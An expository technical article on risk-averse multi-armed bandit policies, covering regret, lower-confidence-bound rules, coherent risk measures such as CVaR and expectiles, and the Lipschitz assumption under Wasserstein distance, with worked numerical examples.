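# Risk-averse bandit policies based on lower confidence bounds: coherent risk measures and regret guarantees

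## Bandit problems and the step from average loss to risk

A multi-armed bandit is a model of repeated choice in which the chooser learns about an option only by trying it. William Thompson, a pathologist, described the first version in 1933 with medical trials in mind. He objected to assigning treatments blindly while evidence built up that one of them worked better. The name came two decades later, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush commissioned a machine with two levers that paid out at random, to study how animals and people learn. It became known as the "two-armed bandit", after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) tells this history and notes that technology companies now use bandit algorithms to recommend news, set prices and place advertisements.

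Most bandit theory ranks options by their average outcome. A risk-averse policy ranks them by another measure, such as the average of their worst outcomes, which changes what it has to estimate and what counts as a mistake.

### The model

There are $K$ options, called arms. Arm $i$ has a fixed loss distribution with cumulative distribution function $F_i$, which the policy does not know. The policy makes $n$ pulls, where $n$ is called the horizon. At pull $t$ it chooses an arm $I_t$ based only on its earlier choices and the losses it observed, then observes one loss $X_t$ drawn from $F_{I_t}$. It does not observe the losses the other arms would have given. Repeated pulls of one arm give independent losses, and losses from one arm carry no information about another. The number of times the policy pulls arm $i$ in the first $t$ pulls is $T_i(t)$.

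Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a two-lever machine after five pulls of each lever. If each payout is converted to a loss by subtracting it from ten dollars, the left lever's losses are 10, 0, 10, 10, 0 and the right lever's are 0, 10, 10, 10, 10. The averages are 6 and 8, so the left lever looks better, but a single pull accounts for the whole difference. Suppose 20 pulls remain. A player who stays with the left lever (exploiting) may never learn that the right one is better, while a player who goes back to the right lever (exploring) loses more on average with each pull if the left one is in fact better.

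The obvious policy, which pulls each arm once and then always pulls the arm with the lowest average loss so far, can settle permanently on the worse arm. Suppose arm 1 gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.4, arm 2 gives a loss of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give a loss of 0. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the first pull of arm 1 gives a loss of 1 and the first pull of arm 2 gives a loss of 0. Arm 2's average then stays below 1 and arm 1's average stays at 1, so the policy never pulls arm 1 again. In these runs, the expected excess loss grows in proportion to the horizon.

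### Regret and the confidence-bound rule

Regret puts a number on that damage. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean loss of arm $i$ and $\mu^* = \min_i \mu_i$ the lowest mean. The regret for the mean after $n$ pulls is

$$R_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^n X_t\Big] - n\mu^*,$$

the expected total loss in excess of what someone who knew the best arm would expect to pay. Each pull of arm $i$ adds $\mu_i$ to the expected total, so grouping the pulls by arm gives

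$$R_n = \sum_{i=1}^K g_i\,\mathbb{E}[T_i(n)], \qquad g_i = \mu_i - \mu^*.$$

Nearly every proof in the field uses this identity. It reduces the question to counting pulls, because a policy has low regret if it rarely pulls arms with a large mean gap $g_i$. If $R_n/n$ tends to zero, the policy picks a best arm almost all the time in the long run, which the greedy rule above fails to do.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the rule that most later work adapts. They state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and call it UCB1, for upper confidence bound. For losses in the same range it becomes a lower bound. Pull every arm once; after $t$ pulls, choose the arm with the smallest value of

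$$\hat\mu_i - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_i(t)}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average loss seen on arm $i$. The square root is an error margin, wide enough that the true mean lies above the index with high probability. An arm can therefore have a low index for two reasons, a low average or a small number of pulls. Pulling it narrows its margin and raises the index unless its losses really are low. Meanwhile $\ln t$ creeps upward, so a neglected arm eventually gets another chance. The name for this way of choosing is optimism: the policy judges an uncertain arm by the best value still consistent with the data.

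Auer and colleagues proved that for every horizon $n$ the regret of this rule is at most

$$8\sum_{i:\,g_i>0}\frac{\ln n}{g_i} + \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_{i=1}^K g_i .$$

The gap is in the denominator because close arms are hard to tell apart. Distinguishing them takes on the order of $\ln n / g_i^2$ pulls, each of which adds $g_i$ to the regret. With two arms and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 737 at 10,000 pulls and about 1,106 at a million, so a hundredfold longer horizon raises it by half. Below about 7,100 pulls, the bound is useless because it exceeds $0.1n$, the regret from pulling the worse arm every time.

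Logarithmic growth is the best achievable rate. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that, for policies that do well across a family of problems, the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm must grow at least like $\ln n$. Auer and colleagues added a simple rule whose guarantee holds at every finite horizon and requires no knowledge of the loss distributions beyond their range. The constant 8 can be improved, and a more complicated rule in the same paper brings the corresponding factor close to 1/2.

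### Where the average misleads

All of this assumes that the goal is to find the arm with the lowest mean loss. Medical trials, the original motivation for bandits, are also the standard counterexample. *Risk-Aversion in Multi-armed Bandits* (Sani, Lazaric and Munos, 2013) points out that the treatment that works best on average may vary a good deal in effect between patients and harm some of them. *Index-Based Policy for Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandit* (Xu, Haskell and Ye, 2018) makes the same point about side effects that are mild on average but occasionally serious.

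Suppose every patient given treatment A is ill for three days, while of every 100 patients given treatment B, 95 are ill for one day and five for 30 days. The mean loss is 3 days for A and 2.45 for B, so a policy that minimises regret for the mean will settle on B, and each patient given A adds 0.55 days to its regret. A better learning algorithm would only send patients to B sooner. But the average loss among the worst-off 5 per cent of patients, the kind of quantity that conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures, is 3 days under A and 30 under B.

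Investors face a version of the same problem. Harry Markowitz argued in 1952 that they must care about more than expected return, since maximising it would ordinarily mean putting all their money into a single stock. He proposed minimising the variance of the portfolio's return subject to a constraint on its expected return. The first risk-averse bandit rules adopted this combination of mean and variance, but variance penalises better-than-expected outcomes as heavily as worse-than-expected ones. Used alone, it also ranks a certain loss of 3 ahead of a coin toss between losses of 1 and 2, even though the coin toss always gives a smaller loss.

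In the general formulation, one chooses a risk measure $\rho$, which assigns a number to each loss distribution. Lower numbers are better, so the best arm is the one with the smallest $\rho(F_i)$. Choosing the mean as $\rho$ gives the classical problem.

### Estimating more than an average

A policy that cares only about means can keep one running average per arm. For most other risk measures that summary discards what matters, and the policy needs an estimate of the whole distribution. The usual choice is the empirical distribution, which gives equal weight to each observed loss. If $X_{i,1},\dots,X_{i,s}$ are the first $s$ losses from arm $i$, then

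$$\hat F_{i,s}(x) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\mathbf{1}\{X_{i,j}\le x\},$$

the fraction of observed losses no larger than $x$. For the left lever above, $\hat F$ is 0 below zero, 0.4 from zero up to ten, and 1 from ten onwards. The estimate of the arm's risk is then $\rho(\hat F_{i,s})$, the risk measure applied to the data as if the data were the true distribution.

Such an estimate can be badly wrong about the large losses that a risk-averse policy is meant to avoid. If 20 patients receive treatment B, the chance that none of them has the bad reaction is $0.95^{20}$, about 36 per cent. When none does, the empirical distribution puts all its weight on one day of illness, and B looks both better and safer than A. A regret guarantee has to limit how often, and for how long, such samples lead the policy to choose the wrong treatment, which requires some assumption about the tails of the loss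 distributions.

The common assumption is that losses are sub-Gaussian: once centred at the mean, their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Formally, a loss $X$ with mean $\mu$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-\mu)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}\qquad\text{for every real }\lambda .$$

It follows that $X$ exceeds its mean by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, and the same bound applies below the mean. For the average of $s$ independent draws, the bound tightens to $e^{-s\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. A normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets the condition exactly, and by Hoeffding's lemma any loss in $[a,b]$ meets it with $\sigma=(b-a)/2$. Exponentially distributed losses do not meet it for any $\sigma$. The margin in UCB1 comes from applying this bound to losses in $[0,1]$,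 for which $\sigma=1/2$. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{2\ln t/s}$ then makes the probability of an error of at least $\varepsilon$ in a given direction at most $t^{-4}$.

*A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) omits the subtraction of $\mu$ and writes the condition for $X$ itself, as $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{rX}]\le r^2\sigma^2/2$ for every real $r$. Read literally, this forces the mean to be zero. Jensen's inequality gives $e^{r\mu}\le\mathbb{E}[e^{rX}]$, hence $r\mu\le r^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $r$ and letting $r$ tend to zero gives $\mu\le 0$ for positive $r$ and $\mu\ge 0$ for negative $r$. Every arm would then have the same mean, and a constant loss of 3 days would fail the condition even though it has no randomness. This is a slip in notation. Lattimore and Szepesvári state the zero-mean consequence as a lemma and adopt the convention that a variable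 with non-zero mean counts as sub-Gaussian when its deviation from the mean does.

### Losses, rewards and the direction of the bound

From here on, every outcome is a loss, so lower risk is better. Some papers use rewards instead, which reverses the effect of a lower confidence bound. Subtracting the error margin from an estimated loss makes an uncertain arm look better, so the policy tries it, while subtracting the margin from an estimated reward makes the same arm look worse, so the policy avoids it.

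Two early rules are both described as using a lower confidence bound, but one is optimistic and the other pessimistic. Sani and colleagues minimise a mixture of variance and negative mean reward, so their lower bound is optimistic. Galichet, Sebag and Teytaud (2013), in *Exploration vs Exploitation vs Safety*, work with rewards. Their algorithm, MARAB (Multi-Armed Risk-Aware Bandit), picks the arm with the largest estimated CVaR minus a margin, which in terms of losses means minimising an upper bound on risk. If two arms have the same estimate, MARAB picks the one it has pulled more often, and an arm that starts badly may never be pulled again. Galichet and colleagues defend this caution for settings where exploration itself is dangerous, and warn in a footnote against confusing their bound with that of Sani and colleagues.

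The CVaR level also changes meaning. Galichet and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the fraction of worst outcomes to average. For a loss with confidence level $\alpha$, the averaged fraction is $\tau = 1-\alpha$, so their 0.05 corresponds to $\alpha=0.95$. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* uses the reward version, in which the best arm has the largest CVaR. Tan and colleagues introduce bandits through rewards but define CVaR for losses, so putting rewards directly into their formula would average an arm's best outcomes.

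### Where the idea came from

The use of lower confidence bounds for coherent risk measures (those satisfying four axioms of consistent risk assessment) goes back to a paper by Sani and colleagues that first appeared in 2012. They extended UCB1 to the mean-variance criterion and suggested at the end that the same kind of algorithm could use CVaR in place of the variance. They believed theirs was the first work on risk aversion in bandits, though Lattimore and Szepesvári cite a Bayesian treatment of risk from 2007. Maillard (2013), in *Robust Risk-Averse Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, sought the arm that maximises a coherent risk criterion, again for rewards and therefore with an upper bound. In the same year, Galichet and colleagues applied CVaR to bandits with energy management in mind, but their theory covers only the limiting rule, which is based on each arm's single worst reward. In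 2018, Xu and colleagues posed the problem for losses and a general coherent risk measure, proposed a lower-confidence-bound policy, and proved regret bounds for three particular measures, including CVaR. Turinici (2026), in *Softmax gradient policy for variance minimization and risk-averse multi armed bandits*, reviews this line of work and finds that most risk-aware bandit algorithms rely on confidence bounds.

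## Coherent risk measures

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four axioms for the risk measures that banks and regulators use to set capital reserves, and called a measure coherent if it satisfies all four. Xu and colleagues applied the axioms to bandits, where part of the original argument for them does not hold. Some of the measures that Xu and colleagues analyse do not satisfy the axioms.

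### The axioms

Let $X$ and $Y$ be random losses that depend on the same uncertain events. A risk measure $\rho$ is coherent if it has four properties:

- Monotonicity: if $X\le Y$ whatever happens, then $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$.
- Translation equivariance: $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ for every constant $c$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(tX)=t\rho(X)$ for every $t>0$.
- Convexity: $\rho(\lambda X+(1-\lambda)Y)\le\lambda\rho(X)+(1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

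Someone whose risk measure violates monotonicity can prefer an option whose loss is never smaller than the alternative's and is sometimes larger, a preference hardly anyone defends. Translation equivariance means that adding a sure loss of 3 raises the risk by exactly 3, which puts risk on the same scale as losses. It also means that past losses do not affect how a person ranks the remaining gambles, although real people's rankings often do depend on them.

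Positive homogeneity makes rankings independent of units, so converting days of illness to hours multiplies every risk by 24 without changing their order. But it also implies that a holding ten times as large is ten times as risky, which is doubtful for an investor whose sales would push the price down. In 2002 Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied dropped this axiom and kept the other three, which define the wider class of convex risk measures.

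Convexity favors diversification. Given homogeneity, it is equivalent to subadditivity, $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. Setting $\lambda=1/2$ in the convexity inequality and doubling both sides gives subadditivity, and applying subadditivity to $\lambda X$ and $(1-\lambda)Y$ gives convexity. In banking, the argument for subadditivity is that a firm should not be able to lower its total reported risk by splitting itself into separate units.

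A bandit policy has no portfolio to diversify and never observes how the losses of two arms vary together, so its risk measure must be law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on an arm's loss distribution. Combined with law invariance, the axioms constrain the ranking of single arms. Suppose that for every threshold $x$, arm 1 is no more likely than arm 2 to lose more than $x$. Applying each arm's quantile function to the same uniform random variable gives two losses that have the arms' distributions, and the first never exceeds the second. By monotonicity and law invariance, arm 1's risk is therefore no higher than arm 2's.

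Similarly, under mild continuity conditions, a law-invariant convex measure never falls when an arm's losses spread out around an unchanged mean. This is what risk aversion means when there is nothing to diversify, and a measure can have this property without being coherent. In *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures*, Han, Wang and Wu (2023) construct explicit measures that are monotone and averse to spread but not convex. One is $\mathbb{E}[X]+(1-e^{-\beta D(X)})/\beta$, where $\beta>0$ and $D$ is a suitably scaled measure of deviation from the mean.

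### Value-at-risk and CVaR

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest threshold that the loss stays within with probability at least $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)=\inf\{x:\mathbb{P}(X\le x)\ge\alpha\}.$$

CVaR averages these thresholds from level $\alpha$ upwards. Some authors call it expected shortfall or average value-at-risk. In 2000 Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed how to compute it as a minimum:

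$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1\mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du=\inf_{\xi\in\mathbb{R}}\Big\{\xi+\frac{\mathbb{E}(X-\xi)_+}{1-\alpha}\Big\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. As $\xi$ increases, the first term in the braces grows at rate 1 and the second shrinks at rate $\mathbb{P}(X>\xi)/(1-\alpha)$. The total therefore falls as long as the chance of exceeding $\xi$ is above $1-\alpha$, and stops falling at $\xi=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)$.

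For example, suppose arm A loses 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing, while arm B always loses 0.2. Arm A has the lower mean loss, 0.1 against 0.2. At $\alpha=0.8$, CVaR averages the worst fifth of outcomes. For arm A, half of these are losses of 1 and half are losses of 0, so its CVaR is 0.5, against 0.2 for arm B. The minimisation gives the same value for arm A. The expression in braces is $0.5-4\xi$ when $\xi$ is negative and $0.5+0.5\xi$ when $\xi$ is between 0 and 1, so its minimum is 0.5, at $\xi=0$.

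A common shortcut defines CVaR as $\mathbb{E}[X\mid X\ge\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)]$, the average loss given that the loss reaches the threshold. This agrees with the definition above for continuous distributions, but not for arm A. A's threshold is 0, so every loss reaches it and the shortcut gives the plain mean of 0.1, which ranks A ahead of B. In *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, Acerbi (2001) warns that the shortcut is not coherent in general (he reserves the name CVaR for it and calls the integral expected shortfall). Xu and colleagues introduce CVaR through the shortcut, which is valid under their assumption that losses have a density. However, the integral they print beside it starts at 0 instead of $\alpha$, so it equals the mean divided by $1-\alpha$.

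Value-at-risk is not convex. At $\alpha=0.85$, arm A has a value-at-risk of 0. Two independent losses from arm A are both zero with probability only 0.81, so the value-at-risk of their sum is 1, more than the two separate values combined. CVaR is about 0.67 for each loss and 1.07 for their sum, which is less than the two separate values combined. Value-at-risk also does not depend on the size of losses beyond the quantile, and this defect matters more for a bandit policy. At $\alpha=0.8$, arm A's value-at-risk stays at 0 even if its bad outcome is a loss of 1,000 instead of 1, so a policy based on value-at-risk would continue to choose A over B.

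Coherence can also be interpreted, without reference to portfolios, as caution about the stated probabilities. Ruszczyński and Shapiro (2004) prove in *Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* that, under a continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation, $\rho(X)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}}\mathbb{E}_Q[X]$, over some set $\mathcal{A}$ of probability distributions. For CVaR, this set contains every reweighting that multiplies the probability of any event by at most $1/(1-\alpha)$. At $\alpha=0.8$ the factor is 5, so the probability of arm A's bad outcome can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and the worst-case mean is 0.5. Someone who distrusts the stated probabilities to that extent, and wants to be safe, will minimise CVaR.

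### Spectral measures, distortion measures and Kusuoka's theorem

CVaR gives equal weight to every outcome in the tail and none to the rest. Two arms that differ only in their milder losses therefore tie. Acerbi's spectral risk measures allow other weightings:

$$M_\phi(X)=\int_0^1\phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u(X)\,du .$$

Acerbi proves that $M_\phi$ is coherent exactly when the weight function $\phi$ is non-negative, integrates to 1 and never decreases, so that worse outcomes get at least as much weight as better ones. CVaR is the case where $\phi(u)=1/(1-\alpha)$ for $u\ge\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. Value-at-risk fails the last condition because it would put all the weight at the single point $u=\alpha$ and none on worse outcomes.

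A partial hedge shows that the weights must not decrease as losses get worse. Take two neighbouring slices of the distribution with equal probability and total weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, where the second slice holds the worse losses. Let $Y$ take its larger value $y_2$ where $X$ is smaller and its smaller value $y_1$ where $X$ is larger, and let $X$ vary more than $Y$ so that $X+Y$ keeps the order of $X$. Adding the two positions moves $y_2-y_1$ of loss from the worse slice to the better one, so the risk of the sum exceeds the sum of the risks by $(y_2-y_1)(w_1-w_2)$. This violates subadditivity whenever $w_1>w_2$.

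A spectral measure is estimated from data as a weighted sum of the sorted losses, so a policy can compute it by sorting the losses in an arm's history. Acerbi shows that this estimate is coherent for any fixed number of observations if the weights are non-negative, add up to 1 and do not decrease as the losses get larger.

Distortion measures reweight probabilities instead of quantiles. For non-negative losses,

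$$\rho_w(X)=\int_0^\infty w\big(1-F(x)\big)\,dx,$$

where $w$ is non-decreasing with $w(0)=0$ and $w(1)=1$. Setting $w(p)=p$ gives the mean and $w(p)=\min\{p/(1-\alpha),1\}$ gives CVaR. If $w$ is continuous and concave, which inflates small probabilities of large losses, then $\rho_w$ is a spectral measure with $\phi(u)=w'(1-u)$ and is coherent. With $w(p)=\sqrt p$, arm A has a risk of $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$.

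CVaR is the building block for all the law-invariant coherent measures. Shigeo Kusuoka proved in 2001 that each of them has the form

$$\rho(X)=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\int_0^1\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\,d\mu(\alpha),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of probability distributions over levels $\alpha$. Each $\mu$ prescribes a mixture of CVaRs, and the measure takes the largest value that any of the mixtures gives. A spectral measure needs only one mixture. Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, work out a case that needs many, the mean plus $\lambda$ times the average excess over the mean, with $0\le\lambda\le1$:

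$$\mathbb{E}[X]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}(X-\mathbb{E}[X])_+=\sup_{0\le\kappa\le1}\big\{(1-\lambda\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\lambda\kappa\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\kappa}(X)\big\}.$$

For arm A with $\lambda=1$ the left side is $0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.19$. On the right the best choice is $\kappa=0.1$, which gives $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times1$, again 0.19.

Kusuoka's theorem requires an atomless probability space, one rich enough to support a continuous random variable. It can fail on smaller spaces. For example, if there are only two possible outcomes, with unequal probabilities, the rule "take the loss in the first outcome" is coherent and law-invariant, but no set of CVaR mixtures reproduces it. This problem does not arise for bandits, even when an arm such as A has only two possible losses, because the risk measure must rank every loss distribution, including continuous ones.

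### Statistical objections to coherence

A risk-averse policy has to estimate risk from data, and estimates of coherent measures can be sensitive to errors in that data. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) cites a result of Rama Cont and colleagues that subadditivity conflicts with statistical robustness for spectral measures. Suppose a policy has 100 losses from an arm and computes CVaR at $\alpha=0.8$ by averaging the largest 20. If it records one of those 20 as 1,000 instead of 1, the estimate rises by about 50, while the estimated value-at-risk does not change. This is a serious problem for a policy that learns from small samples. But the insensitivity that makes value-at-risk robust also keeps it at 0 for arm A however large the rare loss becomes, so a decision maker worried about rare losses has to accept a less robust estimate.

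The other objection is that no spectral risk measure except the mean is elicitable, as Ziegel proves. A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule has its lowest expected score only at the true risk, so that one can rank competing forecasts by their average scores. Value-at-risk is elicitable. If two distributions have equal risk under an elicitable measure, any mixture of them must have that risk too. At $\alpha=0.8$, arm A and a certain loss of 0.5 both have a CVaR of 0.5, but an even mixture of the two has a CVaR of 0.625. A policy that divides its pulls evenly between two such arms produces this mixture.

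Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that CVaR is elicitable jointly with value-at-risk, which greatly weakens the objection that CVaR is not elicitable on its own. The objection matters little for bandit policies anyway, because they do not score forecasts.

### Mean-variance, mean-deviation and shortfall

The mean-variance criterion $\mathbb{E}[X]+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(X)$ is convex and translation-equivariant, but it fails monotonicity and positive homogeneity. Like variance alone, it can rank a certain loss ahead of a gamble whose loss is never larger. With $\lambda=1$, a certain loss of 10 scores 10, while a coin toss between losses of 0 and 10 scores $5+25=30$. The criterion can also change its ranking when all losses are scaled by the same factor. Arm A, with mean loss 0.1 and variance 0.09, scores 0.19 and ranks ahead of arm B, which has a certain loss of 0.2 and scores 0.2. If every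 loss doubles, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.4, so B ranks first. Expressing the original losses in a unit half the size would reverse the ranking in the same way.

Replacing the variance with a deviation in the same units as the loss restores homogeneity. Xu and colleagues use

$$\rho(X)=\mu+\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^p\big)^{1/p},\qquad \gamma\ge0,\ p\ge1,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, and present it as an instance of their coherent framework. Only monotonicity is in doubt. Han and colleagues give the criterion: $\gamma$ times the deviation must never exceed the distance from the mean to the worst possible loss. Take an arm that loses 1 with probability $1-q$ and nothing with probability $q$. Its mean is $q$ below its worst loss, and its deviation divided by $q$ is

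$$\big[(1-q)+(1-q)^p\,q^{1-p}\big]^{1/p}.$$

For $p>1$ this grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, so no positive $\gamma$ satisfies the criterion. For $p=1$ it equals $2(1-q)$, which approaches 2 as $q$ shrinks, so $\gamma$ can be at most 1/2. Han and colleagues list half the mean absolute deviation among those that meet the criterion, so $\gamma=1/2$ satisfies it. The measure is therefore coherent only if $\gamma=0$, or if $p=1$ and $\gamma\le1/2$. The losses in this example are only 0 and 1, so the same limits apply when losses are bounded, as Xu and colleagues assume.

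As with variance, the problem arises because the measure penalises outcomes better than the mean. Pichler and Shapiro's version, $\mathbb{E}[X]+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}(X-\mathbb{E}[X])_+^p\big)^{1/p}$, penalises only the excess above the mean and is coherent for every $p\ge1$ when $0\le\lambda\le1$.

Utility-based shortfall risk starts from a convex, increasing function $l$ with $l(0)=0$ that expresses how much the decision maker minds each loss. The risk is the smallest amount $m$ that, subtracted from the loss, makes the position acceptable:

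$$\rho(X)=\inf\{m:\mathbb{E}[l(X-m)]\le0\}.$$

It is always monotone, translation-equivariant and convex. With $l(t)=e^t-1$, an example from Xu and colleagues, it becomes the entropic risk measure $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^X]$, which is 0.16 for arm A and 0.2 for arm B. Multiplying all losses by ten changes these values to 7.7 and 2, so homogeneity fails. The general form $\theta^{-1}\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$ makes the dependence on units explicit, since $\theta$ must change with the unit.

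A short calculation shows which functions $l$ make shortfall homogeneous, assuming $l$ is strictly increasing. Choose a gamble that loses $a$ or gains $b$, with probabilities that make $\mathbb{E}[l(X)]=0$, so its risk is 0. Homogeneity requires the risk to remain 0 when both stakes are multiplied by $t$, which forces $l(ta)/l(a)=l(-tb)/l(-b)$ for all positive $a$, $b$ and $t$. The ratio therefore depends on $t$ alone, and $l$ must be proportional to $|x|^r$ on each side of zero, with the same exponent $r$. Convexity requires $r\ge1$ on the positive side and $r\le1$ on the negative side. What remains is

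$$l(x)=c_1x_+-c_2(-x)_+,\qquad c_1\ge c_2>0 .$$

The resulting risk measure is the expectile, the point where $c_1$ times the average excess above it equals $c_2$ times the average shortfall below it. *Statistical inference for expectile-based risk measures* (2016) confirms that expectiles are coherent exactly when $c_1 \ge c_2$. Ziegel proves that they are also the only law-invariant coherent risk measures that are elicitable.

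| Measure | Arm A | Arm B | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |
| Value-at-risk, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0 | 0.20 | convexity |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.8$ | 0.50 | 0.20 | none |
| Distortion, $w(p)=\sqrt p$ | 0.32 | 0.20 | none |
| Mean plus variance | 0.19 | 0.20 | monotonicity, homogeneity |
| Mean plus half the standard deviation | 0.25 | 0.20 | monotonicity |
| Mean plus half the mean absolute deviation | 0.19 | 0.20 | none |
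| Entropic, $\theta=1$ | 0.16 | 0.20 | homogeneity |
| Expectile, $c_1=4c_2$ | 0.31 | 0.20 | none |

Coherent measures can disagree about which arm is better, so the axioms leave the degree of risk aversion to the decision maker.

Thus, of the three measures that Xu and colleagues analyse, only CVaR is coherent at every setting they allow. Their shortfall theorem also assumes that $l$ is differentiable everywhere on the relevant interval, but the function for an expectile has a kink at zero unless $c_1=c_2$, in which case the expectile is the mean. The only coherent shortfall measure that meets their assumptions is therefore the risk-neutral one.

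None of this undermines their regret bounds, because the proofs depend on how closely each arm's estimated risk follows its true risk and don't use the axioms. It does affect how useful low regret is. The effect is small for shortfall, since entropic risk is monotone and convex, and the user only has to choose $\theta$ with the units in mind. It is more serious for mean-deviation. With $p=2$ and $\gamma=1/2$, an arm that loses 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise loses nothing scores 1.05, while an arm that always loses 1 scores 1, so a policy with low regret under this measure will learn to pull the arm that always loses.

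The proofs also need the risk measure to change at most in proportion to a small change in the loss distribution, and coherence does not guarantee this. The measure with $w(p)=\sqrt p$ is coherent, yet Tan and colleagues use it as their example of a risk measure that violates this condition.

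## The Lipschitz assumption on risk measures

An arm's loss distribution $F$ is unknown, so a policy estimates the arm's risk by $\rho(\hat F)$, where $\hat F$ is the empirical distribution. More pulls bring $\hat F$ closer to $F$, but this helps only if distributions that are close together also have similar risks. The Lipschitz assumption guarantees this by bounding the error in the risk by $L$ times the distance between $\hat F$ and $F$. Whether a risk measure satisfies the assumption, and with what $L$, depends on the distance used.

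### Two distances

The Wasserstein distance between two cumulative distribution functions is the area between their graphs. The supremum distance is the largest vertical gap between them:

$$W_1(F,G)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}|F(x)-G(x)|\,dx,\qquad \|F-G\|_\infty=\sup_x|F(x)-G(x)|.$$

In the earlier example, 20 patients received treatment B without a bad reaction, so the empirical distribution puts all its weight on one day of illness. The true distribution gives 30 days a probability of 0.05. The two cumulative distribution functions therefore differ by 0.05 between one day and 30 days, which makes the supremum distance 0.05 and the Wasserstein distance 0.05 × 29 = 1.45 days. If the bad reaction lasted 300 days, the supremum distance would still be 0.05, but the Wasserstein distance would be 14.95 days.

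Prashanth and Bhat (2022), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, collect three other expressions for the same quantity:

$$W_1(F,G)=\int_0^1|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)|\,du=\inf\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|=\sup_f\,\big|\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(Y)\big| .$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ is the value-at-risk at level $u$, and the integral measures the area in horizontal slices instead of vertical ones. The infimum runs over all joint distributions in which $X$ has distribution $F$ and $Y$ has distribution $G$, and it is the smallest average distance that losses have to move to turn $F$ into $G$. The supremum runs over functions $f$ with $|f(x)-f(y)|\le|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Any such $f$ satisfies $|\mathbb{E}f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(Y)|\le\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$ however $X$ and $Y$ depend on each other, so the supremum cannot exceed the infimum. The proofs below use only this inequality.

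### The definition and the case of CVaR

A risk measure $\rho$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ under a distance $d$ if

$$|\rho(F)-\rho(G)|\le L\,d(F,G)$$

for every pair of distributions in the class under study. Setting $G=\hat F$ turns any bound on the error of the empirical distribution into a bound on the error of the estimated risk. A single statistical result about $\hat F$ therefore covers every Lipschitz risk measure, and only the constant has to be worked out case by case.

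For CVaR the constant under $W_1$ is $1/(1-\alpha)$. The proof by Prashanth and Bhat starts from the formula for CVaR as a minimum. Write

$$H_X(\xi)=\xi+\frac{\mathbb{E}(X-\xi)_+}{1-\alpha},$$

so that $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)$ is the smallest value of $H_X$. For fixed $\xi$, the function $x\mapsto(x-\xi)_+$ is flat up to $\xi$ and has slope 1 afterwards, so it never changes faster than its argument. Hence $\mathbb{E}(X-\xi)_+$ and $\mathbb{E}(Y-\xi)_+$ differ by at most $W_1(F,G)$, and

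$$|H_X(\xi)-H_Y(\xi)|\le\frac{W_1(F,G)}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{for every }\xi .$$

Two functions that are this close everywhere have minimum values that are equally close. To see this, let $\xi^*=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Y)$, where $H_Y$ reaches its minimum. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\le H_X(\xi^*)\le H_Y(\xi^*)+\frac{W_1(F,G)}{1-\alpha}=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)+\frac{W_1(F,G)}{1-\alpha}.$$

Exchanging $X$ and $Y$ gives the same inequality in the other direction, which completes the proof.

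The example of the 20 patients shows that the constant cannot be smaller. At $\alpha=0.95$, treatment B has a CVaR of 30 days, while the empirical distribution has a CVaR of one day. The estimate is 29 days too low, which is the largest error the bound allows (20 × 1.45 = 29 days). The mean, whose constant is 1, is off by only 1.45 days on the same data.

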